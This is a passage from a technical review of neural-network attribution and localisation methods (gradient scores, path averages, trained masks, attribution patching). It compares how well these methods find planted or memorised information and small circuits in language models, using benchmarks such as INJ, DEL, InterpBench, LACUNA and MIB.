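| Procedure | Scores of units 1, 2, 3 | Kept with a budget of 1 | Metric | Kept with a budget of 2 | Metric |
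|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot score | 1, 1, 0.7 | Unit 1 or 2 | 0 | Units 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Path average | 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 | Unit 3 | 0.7 | Unit 3 and unit 1 or 2 | 0.7 |
| Re-scoring after each removal | 1, 1, 0.7, then 1 and 1 | Unit 1 or 2 | 0 | Units 1 and 2 | 1 |

Re-scoring removes unit 3 first, because removing it does the least damage while the pair is intact. The next removal breaks the pair, and by then unit 3 is gone. Letting removed units return, as de Jorge and colleagues do in FORCE, doesn't help here. When only unit 1 is on, the gradients are 0 for unit 1, 1 for unit 2 and 0.7 for unit 3, so the next round switches to unit 2. The round after that switches back to unit 1, and the procedure keeps alternating between these two units, neither of which is useful alone.

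The result of mask optimisation depends on where it starts. With a penalty of 0.6 per unit, the masks change at the rates $m_2-0.6$, $m_1-0.6$ and 0.1:

| Starting masks | Initial rates | Units on at the end | Metric minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 1, 2 and 3 | −0.1 |
| All at 0.5 | −0.1, −0.1, 0.1 | 3 | 0.1 |

A mask that starts fully on stays fully on, although switching everything off would score 0, which is better than −0.1. The pair stays on when $m_1+m_2$ is above 1.2 and goes off when it is below. Increasing the penalty never leaves the mask that started at 1 with only unit 3 on, because the mask loses unit 3 when the penalty exceeds 0.7 and loses the pair as well when it exceeds 1.

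Random gates have the same weakness if they are independent. The average of $m_1m_2$ is then the product of the two average masks, so each unit's gradient still depends on its partner's average mask.

Starting at 0.5 does not always work. Suppose three units contribute 2 in total, but only when all are on. Each has a gradient of $2\times0.5\times0.5=0.5$ at that point, so a penalty of 0.6 per unit switches them all off, even though keeping them would give a net gain of $2-1.8=0.2$. Iteration therefore fixes the error with copies but does not guarantee the best set.

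### The rule for each method

Both examples are sums of products of masks. Any behaviour metric of units that are either on or off can take this form:

$$f(m)=\sum_S c_S\prod_{i\in S}m_i ,$$

where each $S$ is a group of units and $c_S$ is what the group adds beyond its smaller subgroups. For the two copies, the coefficient of the pair is −1. If the same formula also holds for masks between 0 and 1, there is no curvature within units, and the scores are

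$$\text{one-shot}_i=\sum_{S\ni i}c_S,\qquad \text{path average}_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{c_S}{|S|} .$$

The one-shot score gives every member of a group the full coefficient, while the path average divides it equally. Allowing for curvature as well gives these rules:

| Procedure | When the score equals the cost of removing one unit alone | How it treats a group that works only together |
|---|---|---|
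| One-shot score | The metric is a straight line in that unit's mask while the other units are on | Full credit to every member |
| Path average with all masks rising together | The unit does not interact with others, whatever the shape of its own curve | Equal shares |
| Re-scoring after each removal | The metric is a straight line in that unit's mask, given the units still on | Full credit until one member goes, then none |
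| Mask optimisation | No such score | Credit that depends on how far open the other members are |

When the units' effects are linear and additive, all three kinds of score give the same ranking, which is correct for every budget. When each unit's effect is non-linear but the units don't interact, only the path average is guaranteed to be correct. Re-scoring does not correct for saturation within a unit, because removing other units leaves that unit's gradient at the fully-on state near zero.

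### The same patterns in transformers

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built both kinds of interaction into a one-layer transformer with two attention heads. Each head adds 1 to a sum $x$. The output is $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ when the behaviour needs both heads and $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$ when either is enough. They tested a one-shot score, a search that removes connections one at a time, and a trained mask. All three found both heads in the first case. When either head was enough, the one-shot score found neither, and the other two methods each found one. Which one they found depended on the search order or the starting mask.

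Chen and colleagues then ran the methods in reverse, starting with everything off and restoring connections. The results swapped: all three methods now found both backups, but the one-shot score missed both halves of a pair that works only together. Gradients taken at the two ends can therefore separate cases that a path average merges:

| Kind of unit | Gradient with everything on | Gradient with everything off | Path average |
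|---|---|---|---|
| One of two copies | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Half of a pair that works only together | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Independent unit worth 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In such a table, a single saturated unit looks like one of two copies, because it also has a flat gradient when it is on and a steep one when it is off. Ablating the unit alone distinguishes the two cases, because the output changes a lot if the unit is saturated and not at all if it is one of two copies.

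In GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues used the two directions to sort connections into the three kinds, then removed either one or two connections into the same component. Removing one connection sorted as a backup did little, while removing one sorted as working only together with others did about as much damage as removing two. The independent connections contributed the most to the output. The sorting assumes that the searches in both directions should return the same number of connections. If that is wrong, some independent connections end up in the other two groups. Even so, the tests on pairs show that both kinds of interaction occur in a real language model.

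### What attribution patching misses

Kramár and colleagues compared patching effects with attribution patching scores in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They looked for units with a large patching effect but a score close to zero, and found two causes of this mismatch.

A gradient taken at the starting point can miss a large effect when attention is saturated. An attention head scores each earlier token by comparing its key with the current token's query, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. When only one key changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve as its score changes, and the curve is nearly flat where the weight is close to 0 or 1. Suppose a weight is 0.999 and patching the key lowers its score by 10. The slope at the starting point predicts a fall of 0.01, but the weight actually drops to 0.04. The slope also underestimates large increases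 from weights near 0. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) estimates that a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after its score rises by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001.

Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and using the gradient only for the steps after that. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt about the country of Barcelona with Beijing as the contrast, many of the missed units were queries and keys. The correction recovered most of the missed attention units.

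The other cause is cancellation, which occurs when a neuron raises the right answer directly but lowers it through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by only 10% gives −0.99 and a total of 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Slight curvature is enough to cause such errors, so they are hard to foresee.

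To counter cancellation, GradDrop blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting scores. This takes one backward pass per layer. Evidence for cancellation comes from comparing direct and total effects for the three neurons that GradDrop improved most. The direct effect was 5.35 times the total effect for one neuron and 12.2 times for another, while the median ratio among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. The third neuron had no direct effect, so its error must have had another cause, perhaps two indirect effects that cancel each other.

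These failures affected a small minority of units. Cancellation also varies from prompt to prompt, so averaging over many prompts made GradDrop less useful, and Kramár and colleagues recommend plain attribution patching for neurons in that case. But they judged scores against the effect of patching one unit at a time. Patching a redundant copy alone has no effect, so a score of zero counts as correct, and the study does not measure how often attribution patching overlooks backups.

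Their check for missed units comes closer to testing this. It patches random subsets of units and compares the average effect of subsets that include a given unit with that of subsets that do not. In the example with two copies, if each unit is in the subset with probability $p$, a copy scores $p$, because removing it has an effect only when the other copy is also in the subset. With $p=0.5$, the score equals the path average of 0.5. With a small $p$, which Kramár and colleagues favour to keep interactions out of the estimate, the copies still score close to zero.

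### Backups inside attention

The softmax can itself create redundancy. Edin and colleagues describe an attention head with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three tokens with values 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1. Removing the score of either of the first two tokens shifts all the weight to the other, so the output stays at 1. It falls to 0 only when both scores are removed.

Write $a_j$ for a token's score, $s_j$ for its weight and $g_j$ for the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. Then the gradient for the score is

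$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}=s_j\sum_{k\neq j}s_k\,(g_j-g_k) .$$

If all tokens with substantial attention weight carry the same information, their $g$ values are equal and the gradient with respect to their attention scores is almost zero. The neurons and heads that produced those scores then look unimportant too. Recomputing the attention weights exactly for one patched key, as Kramár and colleagues do, would not help, because the true effect of removing one score is also close to zero.

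Edin and colleagues found this pattern in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 instances per input, depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on thresholds they chose for convenience. Better evidence is that removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

To recover the lost signal, Edin and colleagues flatten the softmax during the backward pass, so that the gradient approximates the effect of changing several scores at once. Zhang and Wang found the resulting method less accurate than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. However, they measured accuracy against patching one component at a time, whereas Edin and colleagues set out to estimate joint effects. A method that credits backup components should do badly on such a test, so the result is not evidence against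 using it to choose sets of components.

### Self-repair after ablation

Later parts of the network can also compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated one attention layer of a language model and found that another layer partly compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and would be an obvious cause of such backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same for single attention heads across the whole range of training text, but the repair was imperfect and noisy.

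*Copy Suppression* (2023) suggests that part of this self-repair occurs because later heads suppress less, rather than because they replace a failed component as in the example with two copies. In GPT-2 small, three heads copy the right name to the output, and two later heads suppress it. Ablating the copying heads leaves the later two with less to suppress. These two heads accounted for 39% of the measured self-repair.

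Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this is the general pattern. In each of four language models asked to judge statements true or false, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons' activations in steps from their value on one statement to their value on its opposite, rather than switching the neurons off, and measured the response of 81 later neurons and other directions. Of these, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those 68 worked against the main neurons. Straight lines fitted at three steps predicted the steps in between with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. The opposition was already present in the intact model and shrank in proportion to the main signal.

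This matters for gradients because a proportional response is already part of the gradient. Suppose a main neuron contributes 3 and a later counterweight takes back two-thirds of whatever the main neuron sends:

$$f=3\,m_1-2\,m_1m_2 .$$

Removing the main neuron lowers the metric by 1, exactly matching its one-shot gradient score, although its direct contribution is 3. The counterweight scores −2, so it would come first in a ranking by absolute value, and keeping it alone would reduce the metric to 0. In a signed ranking, the main neuron would come first, and keeping it alone would raise the metric to 3. Self-repair of this kind is therefore more a reason to keep the signs of scores than to average along a path.

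The evidence for proportional responses has limits. Ahmad and colleagues chose the later directions because their outputs favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsehood, so the share of counterweights may not hold for the network as a whole. The responses were also linear only between the two natural values and levelled off beyond them. A contrasting input stays within that range, but a reference of zero may not. Models with two main neurons also showed ordinary interaction, since small changes to both neurons at once moved the later directions by more than the sum of the separate responses.

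### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang measured attribution patching's error on the five most influential components, as a share of the range of true effects. The error ranged from 7% to 69% across 14 combinations of model and task. It was largest for recalling facts, at 42% to 69%, compared with 15% to 22% for completing a sentence with the right name. One attention head in GPT-2 that detects repeated words ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which understated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

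Curvature explains some of these errors much better than others. On the name task in GPT-2, applying the second-order correction in five small steps reduced the error from 18% to 3%, and a ten-point path average for each head did about as well. On the same task in Pythia-410M, applying the correction in a single step raised the error from 22% to 47%, because the curvature changed along the way. For fact recall in that model, the error started at 69%, and neither the five-step correction nor the path average brought it below 63%. This is surprising, because a path that moves one component must converge on the true patching effect if it has enough points. Either the metric changes abruptly between the ten points, or the gradient and the patch differ in some other respect.

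Where the gradient is taken also affects accuracy. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that gradients at the midpoint between the two states stayed close to the measured patching effect. On mirrored sets of inputs, the error of gradients taken at the starting point was about twice as large and had the opposite sign. In numerical integration, the errors from averaging a curve's two ends and from using its midpoint have the same ratio, which is consistent with smooth curvature being the main cause. In the same study, 90% of the patching effect remained with the attention weights held fixed, so saturated attention could have hidden only a small part of it.

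Layer normalisation has long been suspected of causing errors in attribution patching, because it rescales the combined signal at each token and so makes every component's effect depend on all the others. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this with a version of GPT-2 small with all layer normalisation removed. Attribution patching was no more accurate on that version than on the original.

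Averaging over more sentences does not remove the errors either, because they are systematic. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the error and that each component's error tended to recur from prompt to prompt. Because the errors of different components on a single prompt often had the same sign, Zhang, Zheng and Wang patched 256 neurons per layer, used some of them to estimate the typical error, and shifted the scores of all unmeasured neurons by that amount. For Gemma-2-9B, on tasks that included subject-verb agreement, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time patching the highest-scoring neurons. The shift is the same for every unmeasured neuron, so it leaves their signed order unchanged and improves the size of the estimates more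 than the ranking.

Where a neuron's activation is measured makes a large difference. Kramár and colleagues measure it after the neuron's own non-linear function, because the metric is closer to linear in that value. Zhang and Wang's results support this choice. Their second-order correction reduced the error by 56% to 67% for values before the function, but by only 2% to 7% for values after it. Curvature within a single neuron is therefore usually a minor problem when the score uses the later value. However, none of these error measurements capture interactions between units, because they patch one unit at a time and so leave out every cross term.

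## Do the methods find units whose location is known?

In a network trained in the ordinary way, nobody knows which neurons a method should find. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) points out that grading one method by another's choices is circular, because it measures whether the two methods agree, not whether either is correct. Some researchers therefore put the information into chosen weights first, then check whether a method finds those weights.

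### Planting a sentence in chosen neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, ran the first systematic test of this kind. Their INJ benchmark uses 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, too late for the tested models to have read about them. For each sentence, they take a fresh copy of the model and randomly choose 1% or 0.1% of its MLP neurons. They then fine-tune only the outgoing weights of those neurons until the average loss on the sentence falls below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for each correct token. They freeze every other weight, so the changes that store the sentence can only be in the chosen neurons.

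A localisation method then picks a fixed share of the neurons in every layer. Its recall is the share of the planted neurons that it picked. Chang and colleagues compared five methods, and also timed them on one memorised sequence of 80 tokens in Pythia-6.9B:

| Method | Score of a neuron | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Size of its activation times the length of its outgoing weight vector | 0.3 seconds |
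| Slimming | Its mask value after training with a penalty on the sum of the masks | 12 seconds |
| Hard Concrete | Its gate parameter after training with random gates | 1 minute |
| Integrated gradients | Its activation times the average gradient as its layer's activations rise from zero | 43 minutes |
| Zero-Out | Rise in the loss when it alone is set to zero | 8.5 hours |

Slimming and Hard Concrete are both forms of mask optimisation, and the latter uses the hard-concrete gates described earlier. The path average is slow here because it follows a separate path for each layer and each token. With 32 layers, 48 scored tokens and 20 points on each path, it needs about 31,000 gradients. Raising all the masks together along a single path would need 20.

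The next table gives each method's recall, in percent, when 0.1% of the neurons hold the sentence and the method picks 0.1% of all neurons. Picking at random would find 0.1% of the neurons that hold the sentence.

| Method | GPT-2 (124M) | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 56.4 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 46.4 |
| Slimming | 58.9 | 35.4 | 48.3 | 48.5 |
| Zero-Out | 54.1 | 14.3 | 16.5 | Not run |
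| Integrated gradients | 53.5 | 13.8 | 18.0 | 29.3 |
| Activations | 11.1 | 7.5 | 21.6 | 34.0 |

All five methods did far better than chance. In the smallest model, four of them performed almost equally well, but in the larger models the trained masks did much better than the other methods. When the sentence was spread over 1% of the neurons and the methods picked 1%, recall was lower, at 30% to 50% for Hard Concrete and 4% to 21% for integrated gradients. Planting the sentence in a different set of neurons changed recall on GPT-2 by at most 1.5 percentage points.

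Zero-Out measures the exact effect of switching off each neuron alone, which is the quantity that a one-shot score estimates. Its recall is still low in the larger models, so correcting the gradient's errors would not be enough to match the trained masks. Chang and colleagues suggest that mask training does better because it masks many neurons at once, while the other methods score each neuron individually. That is true of Zero-Out but only partly true of their path average, which moves all the neurons in one layer together. The path average could therefore detect a backup neuron in the same layer but not one in another layer.

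They also report that Activations ranks last overall. In both Pythia models, however, the table shows it beating integrated gradients, although it uses no gradient. One possible reason is that it includes the length of the outgoing weight vector, which is what the fine-tuning changed. If fine-tuning lengthened those vectors, Activations could find planted neurons by that added length, which naturally stored information might not produce.

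Even the best results contained many errors. When Hard Concrete picked as many neurons as had been planted in Pythia-6.9B, about half of its picks were wrong. Letting it pick 0.5% of neurons instead of 0.1% raised its recall to 82%, but then only about 16% of its picks were planted neurons.

The planted neurons were spread evenly across layers, which also made the test easier because the methods selected the same share of neurons from every layer. Someone searching a real network would not know how the relevant neurons are distributed. When Chang and colleagues ranked the neurons from all layers together, Hard Concrete's recall in Pythia-6.9B fell from 46% to 29%, and integrated gradients' recall in GPT-2 XL fell from 14% to 2.5%. The scores favoured the bottom layers, and few of the selected neurons were near the top.

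### Deleting a sequence the model already knows

Their DEL benchmark uses text that the models memorised during ordinary training, such as licence terms, poems and mailing addresses. It has 505 sequences for each of the two Pythia models and 105 for GPT-2 XL, including five per model set aside for tuning. A Pythia sequence counted as memorised if the model could reproduce the next 48 tokens almost word for word when given the first 32.

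Since nobody knows where these sequences are stored, DEL measures the effect of setting the selected neurons' outputs to zero. A good selection should erase the target sequence and leave the other memorised sequences intact. Chang and colleagues removed neurons rather than retraining the selected weights because retraining can change an answer even when the selection is poor.

The table shows the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the lowest. The first number is for the target sequence and the second is for the other memorised sequences.

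| Method | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 / 4.8 | 53.2 / 10.5 | 57.7 / 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 / 6.4 | 45.1 / 7.0 | 48.7 / 11.3 |
| Zero-Out | 46.1 / 4.8 | 25.9 / 2.5 | Not run |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 / 3.4 | 30.3 / 2.1 | 32.3 / 4.9 |
| Activations | 29.5 / 4.7 | 25.5 / 6.1 | 26.8 / 8.1 |
| Random | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.2 |

In Pythia-6.9B, removing the roughly 2,500 neurons chosen by Hard Concrete made the model lose 57.7% of the target tokens on average, while removing the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. The result is more impressive because mask training selects a few neurons that are sufficient to reproduce the sequence with the others off, whereas DEL tests whether the model can still produce the sequence without the chosen neurons.

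The same difference may explain the damage to other text. A set of neurons that has to reproduce a sentence largely on its own must include neurons that any text would use, and removing those hurts other sequences too. Integrated gradients did the least damage at this budget, but it also erased much less of the target, so a fairer comparison matches the amount erased. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 0.1% of the neurons with Hard Concrete took 29.2 points off the target and 3.8 off the other sequences, close to the 32.3 and 4.9 for integrated gradients with 0.5%. Results for GPT-2 XL were similar. In Pythia-2.8B, integrated gradients was clearly more selective, with 2.1 points of damage to other sequences against 3.7 for Hard Concrete.

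No method cleanly isolated the neurons for a single sequence. Removing the neurons chosen for one mailing address also damaged other addresses, and removals showed similar overlap among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. In GPT-2 XL, the neurons selected for the order of the zodiac signs overlapped with those for the order of the planets. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the methods fail to separate the neurons or the model uses the same neurons for related texts. If the model does share neurons, removing the ones chosen by even a perfect method would damage related texts too.

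The memories were also spread over many layers. With integrated gradients, removing units from only one layer erased much less of the target than removing the same number across several layers. The exception was a layer near the bottom, where removals damaged all the memorised sequences.

### The missing one-shot score

Chang and colleagues conclude that Slimming and Hard Concrete, which they describe as adapted from network pruning, performed best. They did not test SNIP, so this result is not evidence for it. Unlike SNIP, both methods train a mask over many steps. Slimming starts with every mask at 1, so its first gradient contains the signed one-shot scores, but its final ranking depends on all the training steps that follow.

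A loss-based SNIP score would also be hard to test on INJ, because fine-tuning drives the loss on the planted sentence close to zero, which makes the gradients small.

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) offers more direct evidence on single-gradient scores, although for units larger than neurons. It trains small transformers to carry out a known program in chosen attention heads and MLP blocks. During training, it replaces a component's activation with its value on another input. If the component belongs to the program, the output must change as the program predicts. If it does not, the output must stay the same. This second requirement prevents other components from computing part of the program.

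They tested five search methods on 16 of these models. Attribution patching applied to connections performed poorly, but adding integrated gradients made it highly competitive with the search by Conmy and colleagues, which tests connections by actual replacement. That search clearly beat a mask trained over whole components. The evidence against single-gradient scores agrees with the INJ result for Zero-Out, but these tests also show that mask training does not always perform best.

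The answer key in *InterpBench* depends on the reference value. A component outside the program can still add a constant to the output, because replacing its activation with one from another input would not reveal that contribution. Setting the activation to zero would, so a method that uses zero as its reference could select the component for a good reason and still be marked wrong.

### LACUNA

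The newest test with a known location, released in July 2026, plants the personal data of invented people in language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Boglioni and colleagues use 1,200 profiles with details such as email addresses and driver's licence numbers, and divide them into six groups. Text about each group can change only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the individual weights, while ordinary text, mixed in throughout, updates the whole model. This avoids a weakness they see in INJ, which trains the chosen weights on the new sentence alone.

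The purpose of LACUNA is to evaluate unlearning, which means making a trained model forget particular data. Three groups are to be forgotten and three kept. Boglioni and colleagues tested three unlearning methods:

- SimNPO trains the model away from the unwanted answers and has no localisation step.
- AlphaEdit changes the output weights of selected MLP blocks. Boglioni and colleagues took the choice of early and middle layers from earlier work and did not run a new search.
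- MemFlex uses gradients to find parts of the model where the data to forget and the data to keep behave differently, and edits only those parts.

For comparison, they also gave a simple gradient method the true location and let it edit only those weights.

Precision is measured with an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight ranks above a randomly chosen other weight on a measure of how the method changed it. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Each method's AUC uses the most favourable of several such measures.

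| Method | AUC, 1B model | AUC, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 0.500–0.501 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 0.515–0.516 | 0.512–0.516 |
| Given the true location | 0.913–0.915 | 0.910–0.911 |

Neither of the methods with a localisation step did better than chance. Counting only the components they were allowed to edit did not help.

These scores are weak evidence about methods for ranking neurons, however. LACUNA records which weights an unlearning method changed, and none of the three methods tested is a one-shot score, a path average over neurons or a trained mask. The planted weights are also scattered individually rather than grouped by neuron. The three groups to be forgotten cover 15% of the eligible weights, so a neuron with 2,000 outgoing weights would have about 300 planted ones. Nearly every other neuron would have a similar share, so there would be almost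 no difference to rank them by. Boglioni and colleagues also tried planting the data in complete attention heads and neurons, and the models memorised it about equally well. That version would suit the methods compared here, but the released models use scattered weights because these need no assumptions about the architecture.

The results show that removing a behaviour is weak evidence of having found the weights responsible for it. In the 1B model, SimNPO reduced the share of correct tokens in the unwanted answers to between 1% and 18%, depending on the type of data, but changed the planted weights barely more than the others. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude from controlled experiments that unlearning does not require changing a strictly determined set of parameters.

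Knowing the location still helped in LACUNA. After further training on other people's data, the model edited at the true location leaked the fewest forgotten email addresses. For phone and licence numbers, SimNPO did equally well.

### Do planted locations resemble learned ones?

Planting a sentence in chosen neurons fixes the correct answer before any method runs, so a method's errors can be detected even when other methods make the same ones. But that answer may itself be partly wrong. In Pythia-6.9B, 1% of the neurons have about 21 million outgoing weights, far more than one sentence should need. Fine-tuning may leave many of these neurons with no role, and a method that correctly passes over them loses recall. Chang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point out that recall rose when they planted in a tenth as many neurons, as one would expect if some of the planted neurons had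 been idle.

The opposite error also occurs. The frozen part of the network still has to process the prompt and produce ordinary English, so some unplanted neurons are necessary for the sentence. Zero-Out ranks these neurons highly because removing them destroys the output, but INJ counts each one as a mistake. Part of the gap between Zero-Out and the trained masks could arise because the neurons that store a sentence are not the only ones needed to produce it.

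Random placement is the hardest feature to defend because, in ordinary training, gradient descent determines which neurons store new information. Related texts may end up sharing neurons, as the overlaps in DEL suggest. In INJ, planted sentences cannot share neurons because each copy of the model receives only one sentence. LACUNA is more realistic in this respect because many people's data share the same weights. Its planted weights are also hard to detect. A classifier trained to detect shifts in their distribution scored 0.485, compared with 0.438 for guessing.

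INJ and DEL broadly agree, which is somewhat reassuring, as trained masks led on both planted and naturally memorised text. But the two benchmarks share authors, use overlapping sets of models and test only the recall of exact wording. A method that finds memorised text well may not find a rule such as subject-verb agreement, which has to work in sentences the model has never seen. The programs in *InterpBench* also have to work on new inputs, and there the trained mask lost to a search by replacement, though the units were whole heads and MLP blocks in very small models.

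## Which method finds the smallest set of units that carries a behaviour?

Language models learn subject-verb agreement during training, so the correct set of units isn't known in advance. Researchers therefore switch off everything outside a chosen set and measure how much of the behaviour remains, for sets of different sizes. Matryoshka Attribution, the learned ranking described earlier, leads the main public leaderboard for such tests by a wide margin, but the leaderboard's score mostly reflects large sets. On a measure that gives small sets more weight, integrated gradients does about as well, and for agreement even a single gradient comes close.

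### The benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, compares methods on the same tasks, models and sentence pairs. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues describe it in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). It has four kinds of task:

- In indirect object identification, Mary and John go to a store, John gives an apple to someone, and the model must name Mary.
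- In arithmetic, the model adds or subtracts numbers of up to two digits.
- Multiple-choice questions ask for the colour of an object. The prompt already gives the colour, so the task tests only whether the model can pick the right letter.
- ARC consists of school science questions with four choices, in an easy and a hard version.

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. MIB uses only the twelve pairs of task and model in which the model answers at least 75% of the questions correctly. Researchers rank units on a training set and tune their methods on a validation set. The leaderboard evaluates uploaded rankings on a private test set, which for the name task contains names and objects absent from the public data.

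Every sentence has a fixed partner with a different right answer, and units outside the set take their values from that partner. The evaluation keeps the top 0.1% of the ranking, then 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and so on up to 50% and finally everything. At each size it computes faithfulness, the share of the behaviour that survives. The main score, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under the resulting curve:

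$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(p)\,dp ,$$

where $f(p)$ is the faithfulness of the set that keeps a share $p$ of the units. "Circuit" is the field's word for a set of components, or of the connections between them, that produces a behaviour.

### What CPR rewards

Arora and colleagues, who developed Matryoshka Attribution, point out two flaws in CPR. The first is that faithfulness has no upper limit. In pythia-1b, the logit difference for agreement is 3.48 with every unit on, and about −3.48 if every unit takes its value from the partner sentence. A set that raises the difference to 10.44 therefore has a faithfulness of $(10.44+3.48)/6.96=2$. A method can reach such a score by leaving out the neurons that work against agreement. The set then exaggerates the behaviour, and the excess can offset low scores at sizes where the behaviour is missing.

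The other flaw is that large sets dominate the area. All set sizes up to 1% of the units together cover 1% of its width, while the step from 50% to 100% covers half. A random ranking scores about 0.25 just because faithfulness rises from roughly 0 to 1 over that last step.

Compactness, the measure that Arora and colleagues propose instead, replaces the logit difference with $a(k)$, the share of sentences on which the masked model still prefers the right answer to the partner's answer. It then averages over the logarithm of the set size $k$:

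$$\text{compactness}=\frac{1}{\log k_{\max}-\log k_{\min}}\int a(k)\;d\log k .$$

Every doubling of the set now counts equally, and the score can't exceed 1. Consider two hypothetical rankings, and suppose that the model gets every sentence right when faithfulness is 1 or more and none right when it is 0:

| | Faithfulness, 0.1% to 10% kept | Faithfulness, 20% and 50% kept | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
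| First ranking | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second ranking | 0 | 3 | 2.05 | 0.28 |

The first ranking reproduces the behaviour with a thousandth of the units, while the second needs more than a tenth. The first is therefore better on compactness, even though its CPR is half that of the second. However, compactness, like accuracy, misses partial effects.

MIB's second measure, the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), is the area between the faithfulness curve and 1. It penalises sets that exaggerate the behaviour as well as sets that lose part of it, and 0 is the best score. Edin and colleagues note that CMD can penalise a method that scores units correctly. If the method gives an opposing unit a large negative score, it may include that unit because of the score's magnitude, which makes the set's CMD worse.

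How much a path average seems to help depends on the measure. Arad and colleagues list private test results for attribution patching of connections with a single gradient and with gradients averaged over blended inputs (EAP-IG). Across their eleven columns, the average CPR is 0.93 for the single gradient and 1.56 for EAP-IG, which scores higher in every column. The average CMD is 0.08 for the single gradient and 0.07 for EAP-IG. The sets selected with averaging favoured the right answer much more strongly, but were barely closer to the intact model.

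### Heads, blocks and connections

Matryoshka Attribution scores 5.6 on the official leaderboard for rankings of connections, and the runner-up scores 1.95. Its lead ranges from 46% to 343%, depending on the task and model. The best entries a year earlier combined older methods. One used EAP-IG scores as the starting point for training a mask over connections, which raised CPR on the name task in GPT-2 from 1.85 to 2.37 but made no difference on multiple-choice questions in Qwen.

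Arora and colleagues also re-tuned the older methods themselves. The table gives averages over the twelve pairs on the validation set, with the number of backward passes per task:

| Units | Method | CPR | Compactness | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Input-times-gradient | 0.46 | 0.15 | 100–1,000 |
| | Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 | 1,000–10,000 |
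| | Node Pruning | 1.35 | 0.36 | 3,000 |
| | DBM | 1.48 | 0.31 | 3,000 |
| | Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 | 500 |
| Connections | EAP-IG, 5 steps | 1.56 | 0.93 | 500–5,000 |
| | Edge Pruning | 2.53 | 0.56 | 5,000 |
| | Matryoshka Attribution | 6.59 | 0.83 | 5,000 |

For heads and blocks, Matryoshka Attribution has a clear lead on CPR but is only slightly better than integrated gradients on compactness. For connections, EAP-IG is more compact than Matryoshka Attribution, although sampling budgets log-uniformly, which gives small sets more training, roughly closes the gap. Someone looking for the smallest set of connections would therefore have little reason to prefer the default version of Matryoshka Attribution, even though the method tops the leaderboard.

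Methods with similar compactness can have very different CPR. On the three pairs where Arora and colleagues list uniform gradient sampling, the mask learner of Li and Janson, its compactness is 0.86, 0.99 and 0.95, similar to Matryoshka Attribution's 0.74, 0.96 and 0.96. But its CPR is between 0.96 and 1.08, while Matryoshka Attribution scores 10.59, 4.03 and 7.24.

Learning improves CPR beyond what the first gradients provide. Without learning, Matryoshka Attribution had a CPR of 1.33 on heads and blocks, almost the same as expected gradients (1.31), which is consistent with the first-step theorem. Its compactness was 0.47. The later learning steps added 0.73 to CPR but only about 0.01 to compactness.

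The weak result for a single gradient comes mainly from MLP blocks. In Arora and colleagues' comparison, the poorly performing gradient methods ranked these blocks differently from Matryoshka Attribution but ranked the attention heads similarly. The stronger methods, including expected gradients and the trained masks, ranked both similarly to Matryoshka Attribution.

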